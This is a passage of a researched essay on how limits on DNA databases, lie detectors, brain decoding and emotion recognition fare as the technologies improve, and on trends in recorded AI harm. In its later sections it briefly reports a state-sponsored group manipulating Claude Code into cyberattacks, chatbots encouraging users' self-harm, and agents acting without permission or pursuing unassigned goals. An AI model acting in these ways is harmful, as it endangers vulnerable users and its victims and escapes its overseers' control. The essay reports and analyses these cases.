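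These findings changed what examiners say in court more than what police collect. The Justice Department now tells its examiners not to claim a zero error rate. No government deleted its fingerprint database because of the error studies. The large deletion in Britain resulted from *S and Marper*, a privacy case.

### Whether the limits came too late

Arguments about DNA moved from reliability to database scope, as expected, but the history only partly supports the idea that better accuracy caused the databases to expand. Virginia began collecting offenders' DNA in 1989, the year of the *Castro* ruling and years before the statistical dispute ended. Fingerprint collections grew enormously while nobody knew the error rate. Governments apparently need only believe that a method works to expand its use. Proof mattered more in court, where Kennedy could treat the value of DNA evidence as settled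 and ask only how intrusive the swab was.

Critics recognized the problem of scope before the science improved. The scientists and lawyers who met at Banbury in 1988, as Castro's lawyers were preparing their challenge, also discussed privacy and the construction of databases. The first National Research Council committee considered data banks and the storage of samples, but the council left both outside the remit of its second committee, which concentrated on laboratory error and statistics. Even so, the dispute about reliability probably took up much of the attention of the scientists best placed to influence the rules.

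By the time courts considered scope, the databases were already large. The FBI's *NDIS Statistics* (2012) listed more than 1.2 million arrestee profiles in the August before the justices heard *King*, and 28 states already had laws authorising arrestee collection. A ruling for King would have upset all of them. In Britain, a late limit still shrank the database, because the law named the people whose records police had to delete and the government carried it out. But the deletions began more than four years after the court's ruling, and the database later grew again. British ministers have called face recognition the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching, a technology whose database a court had to cut back.

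Britain's duty to destroy samples may matter more than the number of profiles. A CODIS profile reveals little beyond identity and close family, but the FBI also keeps the swab, which contains the person's whole genome. If laboratories learn to read more from old samples, the FBI could apply the new method to millions of people without contacting them, while British police would have to swab people again.

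## Lie detection, brain decoding and cognitive liberty

American courts have kept lie detector results out of most trials for a century, and since 1988 federal law has barred most private employers from using the tests. The main stated reason is that lie detectors make too many mistakes. Unlike DNA testing, lie detection has hardly improved, so these limits have never been applied to an accurate tool. Brain scanners and language models may eventually provide one. The stated reason for some of the limits would then no longer hold, but others are worded to cover even a perfectly accurate machine.

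### From blood pressure to the polygraph

*Frye's Backstory* (2014) retells the case of James Frye, who confessed to a murder, retracted the confession, and wanted his jury to hear from William Moulton Marston, a psychologist who claimed he could detect lies from blood pressure. Marston thought that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes effort, and that this effort raises blood pressure. He expected a truthful person's pressure to start high from nerves and then fall, and a liar's to rise as the questions approached the crime.

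The trial judge refused to admit the lie detection test, and an appeal court agreed. In *Frye v. The United States*, Van Orsdel (1923) held that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance" in its field before an expert may testify about its results, and that this test had not yet done so. He raised no other objection, so agreement among physiologists and psychologists would have been enough to admit it. DNA evidence later met a version of the same standard.

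The polygraph records blood pressure, breathing and sweat while an examiner asks questions. Lying can change all three, but so can fear, anger or embarrassment. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), almost a century of research gives little reason to expect extremely high accuracy, and further investment would bring only modest gains. Face recognition had better prospects because a good photograph contains enough information to tell most people apart, whereas a pulse may not contain enough to distinguish a liar from a frightened person telling the truth.

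### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The Council had reviewed the polygraph mainly to judge whether the Department of Energy should use it to look for spies in its laboratories. Its committee found 57 usable studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The median for the laboratory data was 0.86, and the committee thought accuracy would be lower in real screening.

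To be generous to the polygraph, the committee assumed an index of 0.90 and imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

If p is the share of people who are spies, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of loyal employees who fail, the fraction of those who fail that are spies is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). At the sensitive threshold, p is 0.1%, s is 80% and f is 16%, so 0.5% of those who fail are spies. For that figure to reach half, f would have to drop to about 0.08%, a two-hundredth of its value. The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs.

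Face recognition has the same problem when few passers-by are wanted, but police can check a match against an identity document. The Council pointed out that a failed polygraph cannot be checked with a more accurate test, and advised agencies to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate.

The Department of Energy later cut the number of employees covered by its testing programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service. It adopted a "specific-cause" standard, testing employees for reasons such as a particular incident or another agency's request for a test before a transfer, but kept some random testing.

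The committee found that even an inaccurate polygraph can be useful, because people who believe in it may confess or may never apply for a sensitive job. One examiner called the polygraph "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod". Interrogators can therefore use a lie detector to intimidate people before it works, and better accuracy would make the threat more credible.

### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

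By the late 1980s American employers and agencies were giving more than two million polygraph tests a year. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources reported in *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) that about 70% were for job applicants, 15% were random checks on employees, and 15% investigated a specific loss. A witness calculated that at least 400,000 honest workers a year suffered at work because a test wrongly labelled them deceptive. The committee added that even a test with 95% accuracy would wrongly label 47 innocent people as liars for every 1,000 people tested, which fits a group where about one person in 20 is lying.

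The senators decided to ban the kinds of test that had no evidence of validity and to regulate the kind that had some. Employers would be able to ask an employee to take a test only while investigating a specific loss, and only if they reasonably suspected that employee. They could not punish anyone on the result alone. Congress passed the law in 1988, and Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that it would eliminate 85% of the tests then in use.

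Congress passed the law mainly because polygraphs are unreliable, but that alone hardly explains several of its features. Congress exempted government employers, though screening applicants for government jobs is no easier. The Senate bill prohibited questions about religion, race, sex, politics and trade unions, which would be just as objectionable if the machine never made mistakes. The committee also complained that employers used the test to justify decisions they could not otherwise defend. Supporters of earlier bills had argued that polygraphs violate privacy, according to the summary of the House Subcommittee on Employment Opportunities' *Polygraphs in the Workplace* (1985).

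The Act also covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge honesty, however accurate they are. An employer with a perfect brain scanner would have to persuade Congress to change the law, whereas Frye's lawyers needed only to persuade scientists. But much of the case for the Act rests on error rates, so a perfect scanner would give employers a strong argument for repeal.

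Whether the Act covers newer tools is less clear. It left out written honesty tests, and Cross reports that employers were soon exploring these and recorded telephone interviews as alternatives. Software that judges an applicant's honesty from written answers could be either a device like those the Act names or a modern written test.

### Whether juries should hear an accurate lie detector

In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an airman had a constitutional right to present a polygraph result in his defence. Edward Scheffer had tested positive for methamphetamine while working as an informant for Air Force investigators. He said he had not knowingly taken the drug, and wanted to support this with a polygraph done three days after the urine sample. A military rule excluded all polygraph evidence and any mention that a person had taken or refused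 a test.

Eight of the nine justices upheld the rule because there was no agreement on whether polygraphs worked. Justice Clarence Thomas cited estimates of accuracy ranging from 87% down to about that of a coin toss. He also argued that deciding who is telling the truth is the jury's job, however accurate the polygraph. He said a fingerprint expert tells jurors something they could not see for themselves, while a polygraph examiner only adds another opinion about the witness. On this view "the jury is the lie detector", and a more accurate machine would be a greater threat to its role.

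Only three other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, thought it underestimated jurors. He doubted that a total ban was wise and suggested that a later case might present a stronger argument for admitting polygraph evidence. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, objected that the rule would exclude a polygraph even if it were more reliable than the urine test that helped convict Scheffer. Five justices therefore rejected the only major ground for the ban that would have grown stronger as the technology improved.

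Judge Jane Stranch considered a similar question about brain scans in her opinion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012). Prosecutors had charged Semrau, a psychologist, with billing government health insurers for more expensive care than his companies provided. Cephos, a company selling lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tested him for free. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Steven Laken, who ran Cephos, looked for activity that earlier studies had linked to lying.

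A scan about the main billing charges found Semrau truthful. A scan about a separate set of charges found him deceptive. Laken blamed this on tiredness, and a repeat scan found Semrau truthful. Laken explained that in one study the method had recognised only 6% of truthful people as truthful. The judges saw that this reasoning would justify retesting anyone until they passed. Laken's studies had reported accuracies of 86% to 97%, but a more realistic one, which used a mock sabotage, was 71% accurate. None had included anyone over 50, and Semrau was 63.

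The appeal court upheld the exclusion of the scans. Its opinion noted that outside the laboratory there is often no way to know who lied, a difficulty that better engineering might not solve. Face recognition developers can train and test on pictures whose subjects they know, but only Semrau knew whether he had meant to defraud anyone, so nobody could check the scanner's results against the truth. This makes accuracy hard to achieve and to prove, which probably explains much of why limits on lie detection have outlasted Virginia's ban on face recognition.

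Some objections would remain even if the scanner were reliable. The result covered Semrau's answers as a group, so he could have lied on the ones that mattered most. The scan also measured what he believed at the time, several years after the billing. The judges still allowed that a trial court might one day admit such evidence, a prospect they called "perhaps, a little scary". Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) likewise called the decision right "at least based on what we know now".

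### Accusing people with an algorithm's help

Language software can now look for lies in ordinary writing, without sensors or an examiner. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested how such software affects people's willingness to accuse others of lying. They asked online volunteers to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained Google's BERT language model on 1,536 of the statements. The model classified 67% correctly, catching 81% of the lies but also labelling 47% of the true statements as lies.

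Another 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half of all the statements were false. They earned a bonus for judging correctly, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus even if the writer had told the truth. Without the algorithm, only 19% of judges accused the writer of lying, and judges overall did no better than chance. When everyone saw the algorithm's verdict, 30% made an accusation. Each condition had 510 judges, and the published percentages convert into these numbers:

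| Condition | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone saw its verdict | 94 | 61 |
| Judges could buy its verdict for 5p | 83 | 79 |

Almost all the extra accusations were correct when every judge saw the verdict, but wrong accusations rose by about a third when judges had to choose to see it. Just under a third of judges bought the verdict. Of the buyers who were told that the statement was a lie, 85% made the accusation, compared with 40% of judges who received the same verdict without asking. Judges who asked for the verdict but could not get it made accusations at about the same rate as everyone else, so the buyers were not simply more suspicious people.

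So a tool that was wrong a third of the time still made people accuse writers of lying more often. Only pennies were at stake and the judges never met the writers, so the effect may be smaller between colleagues or spouses. But if a company used such a tool to screen every job application, its judges would also be assessing strangers.

Chatbots have so far been a poor substitute for a trained detector. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) had language models judge whether people were lying. In short interrogations, the models correctly labelled about 86% of the lies but only about 20% of the truths, an average close to chance. Newer models may do better, but a strong tendency to call people liars is dangerous in a tool that makes accusation easier.

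### Reading words from the brain

A lie detector estimates whether someone believes what they say. Brain decoding tries to recover the content, such as the words a person is hearing or thinking, and it has advanced much faster. For *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang and colleagues scanned three volunteers with fMRI for 16 hours each while they listened to stories. The researchers then trained a model to predict how each person's brain would respond to a given sequence of words. To decode a new story, they had a language model propose continuations and kept those whose predicted brain responses best matched the scan.

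The decoder usually produced a paraphrase. When a volunteer heard a speaker say that she did not have her driver's licence yet, it produced a sentence saying that she had not started learning to drive. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words against the length of the original, was above 90%. That would make the decoder useless for dictation, but an interrogator might need only the gist.

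| Work | Equipment | Result | What the person had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2023 | fMRI scanner | Gist of stories, with over 90% word errors | Listen for 16 hours, then pay attention |
| Meta's Brain2Qwerty, 2025 | Magnetic sensors in a shielded room | 32% of characters wrong on average, 19% for the best typists | Type memorised sentences while keeping still |
| Kunz and colleagues, 2025 | Electrodes implanted in the brain | 26% to 54% of words wrong, from a 125,000-word vocabulary | Have surgery, then imagine speaking |
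| Tomoyasu Horikawa, 2025 | fMRI scanner | Descriptions good enough to pick a watched video from 100 nearly half the time | Watch many hours of video clips |

Brain2Qwerty decodes the brain activity involved in typing, so it recovers sentences that people are already choosing to write. Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta also tested it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals through the scalp and is the method most consumer headsets use. With EEG, it got 67% of characters wrong. Companies selling headsets today therefore cannot read their customers' sentences.

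The implant study is closer to private thought. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that four people with severe paralysis imagined saying without trying to move. This matters to people who find it exhausting to try to speak. The electrodes also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, such as silent counting. The researchers tested two safeguards. One trained the decoder to ignore inner speech, and the other kept it locked until the user imagined a password, which the software recognised more than 98% of the time.

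The main protection so far has been that decoding requires the person's cooperation. Tang's decoder performed barely above chance on a person it had not been trained on, and volunteers could disrupt it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025, however, Tang and Alexander Huth adapted a decoder to new people with about an hour of scanning, during which participants could watch silent films. The person still has to lie still in a large scanner, and can still think about something else. But a rule that relied on the need for cooperation would depend on a technical limit, much as the old objections to face recognition did. Tang's team also warned that someone could deliberately misuse an inaccurate reading, a plausible risk given the history of the polygraph.

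### A right to one's own mind

Advocates of cognitive liberty want to settle the rules before the tools improve. *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), by the law professor Nita Farahany, describes cognitive liberty as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It would include freedom from mind reading by others and freedom to use devices that read or change one's own mind. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, meaning protection from changes to one's sense of identity.

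The Fifth Amendment partly protects cognitive liberty in American law by stopping the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court let police take blood from a suspected drunk driver against his will because blood is physical evidence, not testimony. The Court also warned that a lie detector, though it measures the body, may draw out responses that are essentially testimonial. Brain scans are even harder to classify. If police show a silent suspect pictures of a murder scene and the scanner registers recognition, they learn what he remembers even though he has said nothing. In *Incriminating Thoughts* (2012), Farahany argued that the division between physical and testimonial evidence breaks down in such cases and may leave much of the mind unprotected. Whether a scan counts as testimony would not depend on the scanner's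 accuracy, although few courts will need to decide the question until scanners work.

Chile acted first, with a 2021 constitutional amendment that required the law to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court applied the amendment to the American company Emotiv, whose EEG headset the former senator Guido Girardi had bought. Emotiv kept his recordings and would not let him export them without a paid licence. The court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to assess the device. Girardi did not have to show that the headset could read his thoughts, so better decoding would not weaken the ruling.

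Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only if it is used, or meant to be used, to identify someone, so a company that read a customer's mood from a brain recording without using the recording to identify them might not be covered. California's law excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a face or a voice. These laws mostly regulate businesses, not police.

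UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It covers neural data and other data that someone could use to infer mental states, and it warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity.

### Whether new rights are necessary

In *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance*, the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz (2022) opposes the new rights and thinks lobbying for them should stop. He argues that creating rights too freely devalues them, and that the proposals treat the brain as more special than it is. International law already protects privacy, and it protects freedom of thought without exceptions. The Emotiv case gives this view some support, since a court could also have ordered a company to delete a customer's recordings under an ordinary data protection law.

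Existing rights are vague about brain data because courts have rarely had to decide what freedom of thought forbids. A specific rule is easier to enforce, as Britain's law on DNA profiles was. But a rule about brains alone would miss software that infers the same things from text, while a general right to privacy would cover both. The stronger reason to legislate now is that companies, police forces and employers do not yet depend on brain data, so a limit would take little away from them.

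Broad bans could also hurt people who want the technology. The physician Joseph Fins criticised Chile's reform in 2022 for concentrating on protection from neurotechnology and neglecting patients' access to it. A person who cannot speak has a strong claim to a device that reads imagined words, and the claim gets stronger as the device becomes more accurate. In the legal cases, the defendants Frye, Scheffer and Semrau all wanted the jury to hear their lie-detection results. If the machines had worked, excluding the results could have sent an innocent person to prison.

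Consent becomes less meaningful when refusing looks like guilt. If an accurate test existed and innocent suspects took it, jurors would wonder about anyone who declined, and employers would wonder about applicants who did. The military rule in *Scheffer* dealt with this by excluding refusals as well as results. The 1988 Act generally bars employers from even requesting a test. These rules matter more as tests become more accurate, because it becomes harder to explain a refusal by pointing to the test's errors.

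### The EU's ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, which explains the ban, begins with doubts about the science, saying that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations and that the systems are unreliable. It then says that the systems can be discriminatory and intrusive, and that workers and students have less power than the institutions watching them. The recital on live face identification, by contrast, begins with concerns about privacy.

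| Reason in Recital 44 | With a perfectly accurate system |
|---|---|
| Weak scientific basis | Falls away |
| Limited reliability across people and situations | Falls away |
| Discriminatory outcomes | Partly remains, since an employer could correctly identify anxious or depressed staff and treat them worse |
| Intrusion on rights and freedoms | Remains, and probably grows |
| Imbalance of power at work and in education | Remains |

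The remaining reasons are enough to support the ban. An employer who knows which workers resent their manager has more power over them than one who guesses badly. But the recital introduces discrimination and intrusion with the word "therefore", as if they followed from the poor science, so a vendor with good test results could argue that the main reason for the ban no longer applies. The ban itself contains no accuracy condition, so the vendor would have to persuade legislators to amend it.

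Outside work and education, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk rather than banning it, so sellers and users have to meet extra duties. Police polygraphs and similar tools are in the same category. The workplace ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. An employer that ran a detector like von Schenk's on its staff's emails would probably fall outside the ban, because the detector analyses words.

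## Whether recorded AI harm has moved toward deliberate use

The AI Incident Database is the closest thing to a record of harm from AI as a whole. Reports of people using AI to deceive or attack others have multiplied since 2022, and they made up more than half of the incidents for 2025. This fits the claim that improvement leads to more deliberate harmful use. But much of the change comes from the arrival of generated video, and reports of other kinds of harm have probably increased too.

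### Sorting incidents by cause

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues the risks of AI, publishes a tracker in which a language model classifies every incident in the database. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes the tool he built. The model summarises the reports on an incident and labels the cause, the type of risk and the kinds of harm. It rates the severity of each harm in a separate step, where it is given only a list of the harms because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes. It also writes a short reason for each decision so that people can trace its errors.

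The cause labels record whether a human or an AI system was mainly responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after release. Under the definitions on the AI Incident Database, an outcome is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The model classifies the type of risk into one of seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious actors, and one of 24 narrower subdomains.

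MIT's domains awkwardly mix causes and harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes classifications that record why an incident happened from those that record what harm it caused, and puts MIT's domains among those that record harm. But "malicious actors" is a cause. Each incident gets only one domain, so a fake election video could go under either malicious actors or misinformation.

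The labels also do not exactly match error harm and misuse harm. The subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" is error harm, but some incidents in other domains are error harm too, such as a chatbot inventing a court case. Misuse harm includes harm from lawful use by governments and companies, much of which the label "malicious actors" probably leaves out.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's current summary reports that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused intentionally rose every year. According to Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. In the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those for 2025, and system failures account for 22% of all incidents. Of the 426 incidents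 with malicious actors, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, a category that includes humiliating sexual images. Very few are cyberattacks.

### Falling shares and rising numbers

The tracker's written summaries mostly give the direction of these trends without yearly percentages, but other published figures allow a rough estimate. Voice&Data reports that the database recorded 346 incidents in 2025. If 57% of them involved malicious actors, that is about 197 incidents, and an eightfold rise since 2022 would mean about 25 that year. Booth also reports that incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October, so the total for 2022 was at most about 154.

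| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | At most 154 | 346 |
| Malicious actors | About 25 | About 197 |
| Everything else | At most 129 | About 149 |
| Malicious actors' share | At least 16% | 57% |

These counts date from different times, so the estimate is crude, but it shows how the share of everything else could fall from as much as 84% to 43% while the number rose. Likewise, if the total grows by 50% a year for two years, it reaches 2.25 times its starting level, so the share caused by errors has to fall by more than 56% before there are fewer of them.

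### From cars and faces to generated video

Booth reports that self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the database before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video (realistic fake footage of real people) have outnumbered all three combined. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

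Recorded harm can shift toward deliberate use because the mix of systems changes, even if no individual system does. Suppose errors account for 80% of incidents involving cars and face recognition, but 10% of those involving generated video. If generated video grows from 20% to 70% of all incidents, the overall share of errors falls from 66% to 31%, although neither kind of system has become more reliable.

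Generated video did not go through the same stages as face recognition, which weakens the comparison. Bad deepfakes in 2018 mostly failed to fool people, and better ones fool more of them. Booth notes that deepfake incidents rose while the quality of deepfakes and access to the tools rapidly improved. So improvement probably widened deliberate use, but there was no earlier period of harm from errors for it to replace.

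### What reaches the database

Journalists decide which events become news, and volunteers and editors decide which news enters the database. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Booth that part of the rise in incidents reflects closer media attention to AI. His summaries of new entries in *AI Incident Roundup*, beginning with Atherton (2026), show how varied the incidents are.

| Kind of entry | Added February to April 2026 | Added May to July 2026 |
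|---|---|---|
| Scams and consumer fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Fake sexual images and sexual harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Misuse of identity, privacy or likeness | 12 | 12 |
| False citations and other faults in formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 9 | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
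| Public bodies and institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Pricing, employment, gambling and profiling | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Atherton warns against reading these groups as measures of how often harm occurred. Of the 25 political entries added between May and July, 14 concern Kosovo. He noticed reports of generated media around the country's election, then worked backwards through the local press. The increase in vehicle entries is also partly due to what he chose to research. Many scams from 2023 and 2024 entered the database only in 2026, after he searched Balkan news sources, so the shares for past years are still changing.

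It is hard to tell whether the database undercounts errors more than misuse. Mengesha and colleagues think news databases favour sudden, dramatic harm that English-speaking victims complain about. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes would probably never appear, which suggests that the database undercounts errors. But it undercounts fraud too. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries for 2025 about investment scams using deepfakes, whereas the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI that year.

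One entry can also represent one victim or thousands. By one estimate that Booth cites, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. Severity matters too, but the tracker's ratings of it are less reliable than its counts. In spot checks, Mylius found that the ratings for about 20% of incidents might differ from a human's by one or two points.

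Booth described the classifier as not yet fully validated. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) has since reported a small test. Two people separately classified ten incidents and then settled their disagreements, and the researchers compared eight language models with the agreed answers. On the cause labels, every model matched those answers more often than the two people had originally matched each other, so the intent labels are probably among the more reliable parts of the tracker. With only ten incidents, however, a single one moves the score on the domain labels by ten percentage points.

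The labels on older incidents may also have changed. In an earlier count, 416 of 988 incidents (42%) were labelled intentional. In a later count, 51% of roughly 1,200 were. If the model had not changed any older labels, about nine in ten of the added incidents would have to be intentional, which is possible but seems less likely than some relabelling. The researchers plan a larger validation study and intend to reclassify the whole database with an updated model, so the published shares could change again.

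### Whether better tools helped attackers

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its programming assistant, Claude Code, into targeting large financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies. Mengesha and colleagues describe this as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out with minimal human intervention. SOCRadar, a security company, says that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents attackers who automated 80% to 90% of some intrusion work and stepped in mainly for high-level decisions.

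This attack is good evidence that capability can enable misuse, because it relied on the same coding skill that customers pay for, and an assistant that wrote bad code would have been little help. The account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. The company may benefit from appearing vigilant and from its product appearing powerful, but admitting that spies had used it was also embarrassing.

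The telecoms company Verizon used Anthropic's records of 793 malicious users between March 2025 and February 2026 in the 2026 edition of its annual study of data breaches. The median user sought help with about 15 different attack techniques, but Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up well-known methods.

Breaches in finance and insurance rose from 927 to 1,300 between the last two editions of Verizon's breach report. Among organisations with at least 1,000 employees, they fell from 117 to 50, which is probably noise. Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were becoming more or less harmful, because no source records which breaches involved AI or how many attacks failed.

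The data on fraud are better. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. In 2025, 4,400 of these complaints mentioned AI and accounted for $632 million, about 7% of that year's losses. The true share is probably higher, because victims often cannot tell whether a face or voice is fake. The FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI, so there is no comparable figure for 2024, and the overall growth in investment fraud could have causes other than AI.

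Persuasion is a more general skill that fraudsters and propagandists would want. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study measured persuasive ability, which someone would still have to use to do harm. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, though the classifier may have put some of them under malicious actors instead.

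A randomised trial in biology in 2026 found no significant benefit for novices who used models from mid-2025. A common fear in this field is that chatbots will help untrained people make weapons, so the result is evidence against a simple link between capability and misuse. It is also a good reason not to infer real-world danger directly from a model's test scores. But the trial could have missed a modest effect, and it is weaker evidence about trained people or the more capable models released since.

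### Chatbots that harm their own users

Some of the most serious recorded harm involved no one acting maliciously. TechRound reports that the database lists 37 cases of violent or unsafe content in 2025, a category that the news site Cybernews called the most severe after analysing the entries. In some of these cases, chatbots gave dangerous advice about self-harm. Atherton's examples include a California teenager who died of an overdose after reportedly asking ChatGPT repeatedly about drug use, and a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a Colorado man's suicidal thoughts. Courts have not established what part the chatbot played in either death.

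These cases are closer to error harm than to misuse harm, because the user needed help and the system responded badly. The tracker may classify them under "human-computer interaction", a domain that Booth says grew in 2025. A fall in "lack of capability" can therefore hide growth in other kinds of failure. Atherton's chatbot group also includes deliberate use. At least four of the 11 entries added between May and July involve people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT about a violent crime. Agents that act without permission also cause harm without a malicious user.

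Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots fail people who are thinking about suicide or self-harm. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. They then took OpenAI's tests of how its models reply and applied them to every major chatbot used in the United States.

| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
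|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations where the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, chatbots became much safer per conversation but still failed more people. The estimate depends heavily on one company's data, and other chatbots may behave worse, especially the companion characters popular with teenagers. Allowing for such errors, the researchers estimate a probability of about 59% that harm per conversation fell while use grew. Matching entries in the incident database rose from 2 to 12, which on its own would suggest that chatbots were rapidly getting worse.

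### Data on use and attempts

The records support a limited version of the claim that better AI systems lead to more deliberate misuse. Reported deliberate harm has grown in number and as a share of incidents, mostly through generated media, and better tools clearly contributed in at least some cases. The records do not show that harm from error has shrunk, or that any one kind of system moved from causing harm mostly through error to causing it mostly through misuse as it improved.

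Answering those questions would require separate figures for each kind of system, so that a surge in fake videos is not mistaken for a change in face recognition. As with police searches, measuring errors would require counting uses and checking a random sample for mistakes.

Misuse is harder to measure because attackers do not disclose their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported. AI companies could publish their total number of accounts, how many they ban for fraud or hacking, and how much effort they put into looking. Without the last figure, readers could not tell whether a rise in bans came from more misuse or more checking. Surveys of randomly chosen adults would also help, since older research suggests that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation.

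Researchers would also have to separate the effect of better capability from that of easier access. They could compare attempted fraud after a company releases a stronger model at the old price with attempted fraud after it makes an existing model free. If attempts per user rose only after the stronger release, capability would be the more likely cause. If total attempts grew only in proportion to the number of users, wider access would explain most of the increase.

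Existing law will not produce most of these figures. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but it does not require the authorities to pool or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over a model, and New York's will do the same from 2027. Neither state law requires public disclosure.

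## How general-purpose AI differs from face recognition

Even complete records of AI harm would not show whether general-purpose AI will follow the path of face recognition. A face matcher does one job, but people use the models behind ChatGPT and Claude for many. Such a model may be skilled enough to help a criminal before it is reliable enough to use in a hospital. It may also cause harm by pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

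### Succeeding half the time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. An agent is a model that runs programs and uses other tools to carry out a task by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The length of a task is the time a human expert takes to do it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on every task, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

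If h is the 50% horizon, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is therefore h divided by 4 to the power 1/b. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, METR puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Suppose its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, a ratio chosen only for illustration. The same curve then gives these limits:

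| Success rate needed | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | About 56 minutes |
| 99% | About 3.5 minutes |

The last row is a rough extrapolation, since eight runs per task cannot measure a 1% failure rate.

How much reliability people need depends on the consequences of failure and who suffers them. A hacker whose model succeeds half the time has a seven in eight chance of at least one success in three independent tries, and can usually ignore the failures. A hospital needs higher reliability because each failure may injure a patient. Honest users can also tolerate failures that do little harm, since a programmer can run tests and discard code that does not work. Still, people may find a model useful for causing harm well before it is safe to rely on.

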